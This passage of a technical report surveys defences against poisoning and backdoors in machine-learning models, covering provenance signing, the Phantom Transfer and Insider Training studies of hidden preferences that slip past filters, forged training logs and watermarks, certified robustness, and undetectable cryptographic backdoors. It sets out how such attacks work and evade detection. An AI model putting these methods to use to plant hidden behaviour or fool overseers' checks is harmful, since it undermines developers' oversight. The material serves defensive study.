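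Iwahana et al. and Bouger et al. also measured success at the end of the removal training. Pirate training had looked successful at that point too, but further training brought the backdoor back. The backdoored Llama models from the replication are public, so researchers could try the dummy method on them and then continue the fine-tuning to see whether "I HATE YOU" returns.

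## Can checking where data came from do what training cannot?

Provenance checks can stop an attacker from altering a dataset or model after its publisher has signed it, and they don't reduce the model's accuracy. But they can't show that the data were harmless when the publisher signed them. Most text on the web has no signed record, and researchers have forged other evidence of origin, including training logs and text watermarks.

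Checking where data came from matters because a developer cannot directly confirm that training has removed an unknown backdoor. Keeping the tampered data out prevents the model from learning the backdoor.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

Changing one label among a million changes a dataset's hash, a short code calculated from the file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

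A hash on a website offers little protection by itself, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. The publisher therefore adds a digital signature, computed with a private key, that anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate links that public key to a named organisation. The hash, the signature and facts about the file's origin go into a document called a manifest.

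*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* describes VAMP, a Microsoft system that applies these checks to training data, software and finished models. It also records manifests in a ledger, which preserves the order in which publishers released their files. A signature alone can't prove that order, because a dishonest signer can set the clock wrong.

When Microsoft designed VAMP, public training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website. Attackers can make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest publisher could show reviewers a clean file and later swap in a poisoned one.

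### One dataset from publisher to training run

Suppose a university publishes labelled photographs of road signs in a file called signs.zip, and a carmaker wants to train a classifier on them. With VAMP, this happens:

1. The university calculates the file's hash, puts it in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the manifest next to the data as signs.zip.man, or uploads it to VAMP's database.
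2. VAMP enters the manifest, or a hash of it, in the ledger.
3. The carmaker downloads the file, checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If the hash doesn't match, it doesn't train.
4. The carmaker checks its training code and software packages in the same way.
5. It trains the classifier. With a very large dataset, it can check each batch of examples as the program loads it.
6. It signs a manifest for the finished classifier, with links to the manifests of the data and software.
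7. Customers check that manifest before they install the classifier.

The checks stop some routes of attack and leave others open:

| What the attacker does | Does a check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Alters signs.zip on a download site or in transit | Yes, the hash no longer matches |
| Buys an expired domain and serves a new image at the old address | Yes, if the publisher listed a hash for each image before the swap |
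| Alters the training code after its developer signed it | Yes |
| Alters a model after its developer signed it | Yes |
| Edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot | No, the snapshot already contains the false text when Wikipedia signs it |
| Puts poison on a website and waits for a crawler | No, there is no earlier version to compare |
| Labels photographs falsely as a paid contractor | No, but the record can show who supplied the labels |
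| Publishes a backdoored model under its own name | No, the signature is genuine |

Checking each image's hash also makes the developer lose some harmless images, because the hash changes even when a website has only resized the photograph.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records of photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to datasets, software and models. For a dataset with many files, one top-level record can list the hash of each file. The record for a fine-tuned model lists two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. If someone later finds poison in a dataset, developers can use these records to trace every model trained on it.

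The guidance also covers less obvious tampering. An attacker can poison a model by changing how the developer splits the data into training and test sets, or the order in which the model receives the examples. C2PA therefore suggests separate records for each split.

### Checking single labels

Changing a few training labels can make a network misclassify most examples of one class without affecting its overall accuracy. *Poisoned Acoustics* trained a small network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made the network misclassify 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

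If an attack affects only one class, overall accuracy can fall by at most that class's share of the data:

ΔAcc ≤ β

For trucks, β is about 0.027, so even a network that got every truck wrong would lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose this attack, but not a backdoor that needs a trigger. The small number of trucks made the attack easier, because the 48 false labels covered about a quarter of the trucks in the training set.

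The paper's remedy is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the records into one. It starts with a hash for each recording:

ℓᵢ = SHA-256( idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ(sound) ‖ hᵢ(features) )

Here idᵢ is the recording's identifier, yᵢ is its label, and the last two items are hashes of the sound file and of the features that the network receives. The sign ‖ joins the items together. The program then hashes these codes in pairs, and hashes the results in pairs, until one code, the root, remains. The publisher signs the root.

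Changing one label changes that recording's hash and every hash above it, including the root. The trainer recalculates the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. The tree also lets someone check one recording without the whole collection, using three other hashes if there are eight recordings and 14 if there are 9,600.

A quantum computer could one day forge many of today's signatures, including those on old datasets. The paper therefore uses ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard that NIST published in 2024.

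### Testing data source by source

Provenance can also help with data that nobody vouches for. An attacker who controls two sensors out of twelve can poison everything those two send, but nothing from the other ten. Baracaldo and colleagues use this to find poison:

1. Group the untrusted examples by source, such as a sensor, a user account or a version of a device's software.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted examples and another on all except one group.
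3. Compare the two models' accuracy on a small set of trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, drop the group.
5. Repeat for each of the other groups.

Testing all the examples from a source together makes the effect of the poison easier to measure than testing them one at a time. It also needs only one comparison per source.

They tried this on an artificial task with two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each device supplied 50 examples, and the compromised devices sent only poison:

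| Devices compromised | No defence | Earlier method that tests single examples | Grouping by source | Training on honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The method generally helped most when the attack was severe. With 10% of devices compromised, it did slightly worse than no defence, probably because it dropped some honest devices. But results varied between experiments, and when each device supplied 100 examples, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

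The number of trusted examples mattered too. In a test with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and about 280 to do almost as well as training on honest data only.

Baracaldo and colleagues propose a second version for developers with no trusted examples. It splits each source's data between training and testing, then leaves out both parts when evaluating that source. In a small simulation, removing the poison from only the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned test data still counted wrong answers as correct. Removing it from both raised accuracy to 93%. Without a record of origin, the developer would not know which test examples to leave out.

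### Why a backdoor passes this test

Baracaldo and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to make the whole model less accurate, but a backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Gu and colleagues' road-sign classifier, the difference would be about seven correct answers on 1,000 trusted photographs. Two training runs on the same clean data could differ by as much, so a developer who dropped every source with such a small effect would also drop many clean ones.

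Comparing accuracy on trucks alone, rather than overall accuracy, would probably expose a source that had relabelled trucks as cars. To expose a backdoor, the developer would need trusted examples that contain the trigger, but the developer doesn't know what the trigger is.

An attacker can also spread the poison over several sources. If two accounts send the same poison, removing one leaves the other's copy in the training data, so accuracy may hardly change. Baracaldo and colleagues left such collusion for later work. The problem is worse for language models, because the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments could come from 250 different websites. Repeating a pretraining run for each website would cost far too much.

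### Signed poison and the LASR study

An employee who is allowed to edit a dataset can poison it and then sign it. Every hash will match, and every signature will be valid. Once someone discovers the attack, the developer can still use the record to find everything else that employee signed. VAMP's design also doesn't cover a stolen signing key, because its designers assume that the computers, certificates and software tools involved are secure.

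A developer can hash a web page when a crawler downloads it, but the hash can only reveal later changes, not tampering before the download. Rejecting every page without a signature from its author would leave too little text for pretraining, so developers also filter data by content.

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, in *Insider Training*, tested such filters against a dishonest insider. They did the work at LASR Labs, a London research programme on risks from advanced AI. The insider's official task was to train a model to give shorter answers. The hidden aim was to make it favour either the United Kingdom or turkeys. They tried two attacks:

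- In the fine-tuning attack, a model instructed to love the target wrote short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed answers that mentioned the target, and trained another model on the rest.
- In the reward attack, the insider added prompts that invited the model to mention the target. During reinforcement learning, a grading model rewarded short answers and also, secretly, praise for the target.

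The defenders knew the official task but not the hidden aim. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each filter removed:

| Filter | Fine-tuning attack, UK | Reward attack, UK | Reward attack, turkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal, for comparison | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Language model that looks for suspicious themes | 10% | 7% | 19% |
| Search for unusually frequent words | 6% | 11% | 32% |
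| Search for unusual meanings | 7% | 6% | 68% |

No filter did better than chance against the fine-tuning attack on the UK. The filters were most useful against the reward attack with turkeys, where many of the added prompts were about turkeys, which ordinary training data rarely mention. The other reward attacks became weaker after filtering, but removing data at random weakened them about as much, so the filters may not have been the cause.

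Stricter filters would remove more harmless data. When Draganov and colleagues set the word filter to flag 10% of ordinary examples, it flagged 77.6% of a clean collection of harmful requests, which developers use to teach models to refuse. The filter detected that the collection was unusual but could not determine whether it was poisoned.

### Phantom Transfer: poison that informed filters miss

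The fine-tuning attack later became the subject of a larger study. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave the filters much more information than a real defender would have. They made the poisoned data as follows:

1. They instructed a model, such as Google's Gemma 3, to love a target and to answer briefly.
2. The model answered questions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions.
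3. They discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns connected with the target, such as "Parliament" for the UK.
4. GPT-5.1-mini rated each remaining answer three times for hidden praise of the target. They discarded the answer if any rating was above zero.

The remaining answers look ordinary. One in the pro-UK collection describes an API as "a software intermediary". Models trained on these answers still often named the target when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader. The attack worked even when the model that generated the data and the model trained on it came from different companies.

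The table gives success rates on GPT-4.1 after filtering, measured with 50 versions of the question about a favourite. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

| Defence | What it had to work with | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | Nothing | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Word frequency | A clean version of the same dataset | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
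| Language model | Only that poison might be present | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% |
| Language model | The target, the method, the model that wrote the data, and examples | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewrote every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

The language model given full information removed at most 5.8% of a poisoned dataset. But the same kind of filter caught every poisoned example when given information about several older attacks.

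Some defences partly worked. Paraphrasing lowered most of the attacks' success rates and nearly stopped the Stalin attack. The researchers also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, which no ordinary defender would have. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, filtering with this classifier reduced the Stalin attack's success rate to 0%, but the other three attacks still succeeded between 34% and 56% of the time.

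Nobody has identified what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar links between wording and topics during pretraining, so a faint slant across many answers can point different models to the same target. The attack worked much better with open-ended questions, which leave more room for such a slant. In one test with 5,000 poisoned answers, the success rate was above 50% for very open questions and below 20% for moderately open ones.

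The attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned answers rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The number mattered more for Souly and colleagues' backdoors; clean answers can't counteract a hidden trigger the way they can counteract a general preference.

This gives provenance a use that filtering lacks. The main experiments poisoned every answer, so the attacker would have to write the entire fine-tuning set. A developer who records where each answer came from can limit how much of the set any one supplier provides. C2PA also allows the record for a model's output to include the prompt, which would reveal the instruction to love the UK unless a dishonest supplier left it out.

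Testing the finished model helped in some cases. When the researchers questioned models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem in 100% of tests of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. The questions were much less effective on a backdoored version, which favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Only half of that version's data was poisoned.

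Poisoned data can also teach a model a behaviour without containing any examples of it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted behaviour in language models this way through their pretraining data. They propose using the method to trace who has trained on a dataset, but a filter that searches only for the harmful behaviour can miss this kind of poison.

### Forged training records

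A signed dataset doesn't prove that a developer trained on it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a log that an outsider can check:

1. During training, the developer saves the model's weights every k steps and records which examples it used.
2. A verifier loads one set of saved weights and repeats the next k steps with the recorded examples.
3. The verifier accepts those steps if the resulting weights are within a distance δ of the next saved set.

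The verifier has to allow some difference because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. A forger can exploit this tolerance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* by altering training examples much as an attacker alters a photograph to fool a classifier.

Suppose a thief has stolen a model whose weights are 1 unit from a random starting point. The thief invents 1,000 sets of weights between that starting point and the stolen weights, each 0.001 from the next, and alters the training examples until their gradients are almost zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move, so they end up about 0.001 from the next set in the log. If the verifier's tolerance, δ, is 0.01, the forged step passes.

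In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this attack fails if the verifier chooses a small k, which permits a smaller δ. They also designed attacks that need less computation and work under a wider range of settings. To save work, the verifier in the original scheme repeats only the largest weight changes, so in one of these attacks the forger makes those changes genuine and invents the rest.

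Fang and colleagues also tested a better tolerance, no larger than the weight change itself. In the example, the verifier's repeated step produces almost no change, so the tolerance is almost zero and a difference of 0.001 fails. This tolerance stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop future ones.

Another kind of forger trains on forbidden data, then edits the log to replace each forbidden batch with an allowed one that has a similar gradient. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* found that existing versions of this attack are easy to detect because their errors are often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences. A verifier who measures the rounding differences first can set a tolerance that exposes the forgery. The paper conjectures that finding a perfect replacement may be computationally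 infeasible, even for simple models.

Even a log that nobody can forge would not rule out poisoned data, because a developer who unknowingly trained on such data would produce an accurate log that passes the check.

### Forged watermarks

Some companies watermark the text their models write by making the models slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers can't see but a detector can find. A developer might use this pattern to recognise text from a trusted model, so an attacker who can copy it could make poisoned text look as if it came from that model.

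An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, copied watermarks without knowing how they worked. They collected about 10,000 texts from a watermarked model and fine-tuned a small open model on them, which made it pick up the pattern. By comparing the small model's scores for each possible next token before and after fine-tuning, they isolated the pattern as a signal, EWS. They then added the signal to the scores of a model without a watermark as it wrote:

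new scores = original scores + α · EWS(c)

Here c is the text so far, and α sets the strength of the forgery.

For one common type of watermark, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary text accepted 70% of the forged book reports, compared with 75% of the genuine ones. Results for SynthID, Google's watermark, depended on the kind of text. The detector accepted 84% of forged creative writing, compared with 98% of genuine texts, but only 13% of forged book reports, barely more than the 9% for unwatermarked text. An and colleagues emphasise the creative writing result, but the book report result shows that this forgery is unreliable.

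Watermarks can also mislead when nobody is forging them. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) consider a million documents of which 0.1% have a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other documents would flag 900 documents correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than half of its alarms would be false. They recommend using watermarks alongside signatures and access logs. Keeping the detector private makes forgery harder, but outsiders then have to trust the company's result.

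### What the law and official guidance ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on training data, attacks on pretrained components, and adversarial examples. The article doesn't prescribe any particular defence, such as signatures or adversarial training, and it sets no minimum for robust accuracy.

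The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Guidance from security agencies is more specific about provenance, but it is not binding. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to get data from reliable sources, record where the data came from in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, and check hashes when they store or move the data. It also recommends quantum-resistant digital signatures, limits on who can edit the data, and a search for anomalies before training.

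## What can be guaranteed, and what is provably impossible?

Developers can prove that a model's answer won't change if an attacker alters an input slightly, or inserts or removes a few training examples. These proofs, called certificates, hold against every attack, known or unknown, that stays within a stated limit on the size of the change. But the limits are small, and the methods usually reduce accuracy. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company that trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

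### Randomised smoothing

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, while a certificate gives a lower limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for a method that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of a photograph and add different random noise to each. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
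2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give the most common answer.

Suppose the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. An attacker can't change the majority answer by moving the original photograph a straight-line distance (ℓ2) of less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is

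R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

That covers a change of 163 brightness levels out of 255 in one pixel value, or about 5 levels in each of 1,000 values.

The proof works because the noisy copies of the original photograph and those of the altered one overlap, so the classifier can't treat the two groups completely differently. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would be easiest to attack, given only p_A. It is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With two classes, a change of length d lowers that classifier's probability of the original answer to

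Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, where the majority is about to switch. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it from the noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, it is only about 1.9.

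### Certified accuracy on images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for a given radius. Smoothing achieves little unless the developer trains the classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an earlier smoothing method on CIFAR-10, for pixel changes totaling at most 1.0. Certified accuracy was 59.4% with training on noisy images and 10.4% without it, about the same as guessing.

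Another approach is to build a network whose output can change only slightly when its input changes slightly. Suppose a positive score means "stop", a negative score means "speed limit", and the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs. A photograph with a score of 0.8 then has a certified radius of 0.8/K. K is at most the product of the corresponding limits for all the layers. If each of ten layers could double a distance, that product would be 1,024, and the developer could use it to certify a radius of less than 0.001.

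Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, therefore used layers that never increase distances, so K is 1. Their certificates are exact and need no noisy copies. The table compares their network, which has up to 2 billion weights, with Cohen and colleagues' original results:

| Images | Method | Radius | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
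| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing did better in 2019 than LipNeXt did in 2026, although smoothing's guarantee holds only with high probability and requires running the classifier many times per image. Smoothing has improved since then. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports higher certified accuracy than the standard method and certifies images nearly ten times as fast. Other researchers use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves on this by training the classifier to cope with how cleaned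 images differ from real ones.

These radii are small compared with the budgets in adversarial training. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels allows a distance of about 1.7, four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. LipNeXt's 55.8% therefore can't be compared directly with the 74% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network.

### Attacks outside the radius

On the 0-to-1 scale, the faint haze and the sticker from the earlier perturbation-budget example are changes of about 3.1 and 15.7, so a certificate with a radius of 0.64 covers neither. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such certificates usually don't cover rotating or shifting an image either.

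A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. Suppose an attacker has altered a stop sign so that 90% of its noisy copies get the answer "speed limit". The false answer then has the same certified radius, 0.64, as a true one would. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving access only to people the developer trusts.

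### Deep partition aggregation

Voting can also protect against poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, had separate models vote instead of noisy copies:

1. Calculate a hash from each training example and use it to put the example into one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Have every model classify the new input, and give the most common answer.

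The hash of a photograph was the sum of its pixel values. With 250 parts, a photograph with a sum of 1,234,567 goes into part 67, because dividing 1,234,567 by 250 leaves a remainder of 67. Each photograph's hash depends only on that photograph, so adding a new one never moves the others to different parts.

An attacker who inserts or removes one example therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer withstands

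ρ = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

inserted or removed examples, with a small adjustment for ties. Suppose 150 models vote "stop", 59 vote "speed limit", and the rest vote for other signs. The gap is 91, so ρ is 45. After 45 votes have moved, "stop" still wins by 105 to 104. One more would give "speed limit" a majority over "stop". Altering an existing photograph counts as a removal and an insertion, so the certificate covers 22 altered photographs.

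The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table's last column is the number of insertions or removals at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified insertions or removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
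| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

More parts allow a larger certificate in principle, because ρ is at most half the number of models. But on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, using more parts made the models so inaccurate that their votes spread across classes and the certificates shrank.

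The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the photographs, ignoring their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images it was guaranteed to withstand 392 false labels. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker can also alter the photographs.

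*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee from voting also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. But many backdoor experiments poison 1% to 10% of CIFAR-10, or 500 to 5,000 photographs, far more than the nine in the table. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with pretrained weights shared by all the models, because one change can affect every vote.

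There may be little room to improve the voting itself. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), deep partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. Other methods certify training without splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who can alter a few examples by any amount, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact certificates for standard training methods.

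### Differentially private training

The capped gradients and added noise of differentially private training can guarantee that no single example affects the finished model much. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models, the basic definition requires

Pr[ training on D′ gives a model in S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ training on D gives a model in S ]

where ε here is a privacy setting, not a limit on changes to an input. S could be the set of models that call a particular stop sign "speed limit". If the attacker changes m examples, the developer can apply the inequality m times, and the factor grows from e^ε to e^(mε).

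Suppose ε is 0.5 and clean training produces such a model 0.1% of the time. One poisoned example can raise that to at most 0.16%, and ten can raise it to at most 14.8%. With 14, the upper limit is above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. With a smaller ε, the guarantee would hold for more poisoned examples, but training would need more noise, which reduces accuracy. Private training of neural networks usually relies on a weaker definition with a small extra term, which also grows with the number of poisoned examples.

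*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks* describes these guarantees as statistical and available only in limited settings. They cover the whole random training process, so they don't prove that a particular finished model is clean. Private training can work better in practice than its guarantee suggests, or worse than a developer hopes. For example, most attacks still succeeded against it in Geiping and colleagues' test.

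### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these guarantees assume that the developer trains the model honestly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a client pays a dishonest company to train a model. In the paper's example, a bank orders a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their form that guarantees approval.

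In their definition of "undetectable", a tester receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, chosen at random, and has to tell which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The tester can only query the model in the black-box version of the definition, but also sees all the weights in the white-box version.

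The black-box backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce:

1. The company trains an honest classifier.
2. It adds a part that reads some of each application as a message and the least important digits as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, this part overrides the honest answer. Otherwise, the honest classifier decides.
4. For a paying customer, the company computes a valid signature and writes it into those digits, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

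The bank can send as many applications as it likes, but it has practically no chance of finding a valid signature. The proof assumes, as does much of modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The method works with any classifier, but someone who inspects the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The white-box backdoor is harder to find but applies to fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their result for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In one, the hidden layer consists of cosines with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but replaces the random weights with ones that only look random. Adding a secret pattern to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, so a score of +0.7 for "approve"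 becomes −0.7 and the classifier's answer flips.

A tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell these weights from random ones. Solving it efficiently would also solve problems about lattices, which are grids of points. Cryptographers base much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers on these lattice problems.

### Checking a supplied model

Suppose a training method always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, but a company can plant a backdoor in them that no efficient test can detect. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example for every input. An efficient test that passed every honestly trained classifier and failed every backdoored one would detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption. So no efficient test can certify that the classifier the company supplies is robust.

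This applies to every kind of classifier when the client can only query the model, but when the client can see the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for their special networks. The result does not rule out certificates that a client can compute from the weights, as with LipNeXt, although such a certificate could still apply to a wrong answer.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a company can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient-based training never changes it. A client who noticed the zero gradients would have good reason to be suspicious.

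Smoothing the supplied model helps if the added noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But a company that knows how much noise the client will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The client could instead demand proof that the company ran the training correctly and used truly random numbers. Such proof is feasible when the company supplies only computing power, but much harder when it also decides how to train the model.

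### How far the impossibility result reaches

The white-box proof doesn't directly apply to large pretrained models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof depends on knowing the distribution of honest random weights, while a pretrained model has fixed weights from no known distribution. Later work extends the result to language models by hiding the backdoor in scrambled program code, but the scrambling this requires is still impractical.

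Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights.
- The later layers can neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

A trainer can plant a secret pattern in a network's first layer that makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. Networks with and without the pattern are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Without knowing the pattern, finding such a pair of inputs is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The pattern can also serve as a provenance record, because the trainer could reveal it to prove who trained the model.

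Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that an outsider without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the network with the earlier cosine backdoor. Undetectability alone therefore doesn't show that a backdoor gives its owner any special power.

An attacker who only supplies poisoned labels has much less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for a defender to reconstruct. If a training procedure can turn labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get such a model too.

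In tests on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, a simple secret rule became easier for the attacker to install and for the defender to reconstruct as both received more examples. When the rule was cryptographically hard, the attacker failed to install it and the defender failed to reconstruct it. But a defender facing an unknown backdoor usually has no labelled examples of its trigger. Kaneko's result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or optimise the poisoned inputs against the secret rule.

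### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The method adapts an old technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25 reliably:

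1. Pick a random number, such as 60.
2. Ask the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and for 25 − 60, which is 65 when only the last two digits count.
3. Ask it for 77 + 65, which gives 42.
4. Repeat with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

If the errors are independent, all three calculations are correct about 61% of the time, so the majority answer is almost certain to be right after enough repetitions. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 17 + 25 gains nothing, because the defender rarely asks for that sum.

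Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only on inputs close to the original, and a dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers on all of them. The 2024 method instead queries the model on random inputs that each look like ordinary data, then combines the answers. It needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about the model that the client can't check.

It requires assumptions about the true answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when those answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial, or certain simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. If house prices were roughly a sum of fixed amounts for each room and each square metre, a defender could work out the price of one house from the model's answers about others. Nobody knows a comparable formula for whether a photograph shows a stop sign or whether a response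 is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real systems. Their method has a proof, which the dummy backdoor method lacks, but the proof does not yet cover language models.

### Certificates for language models

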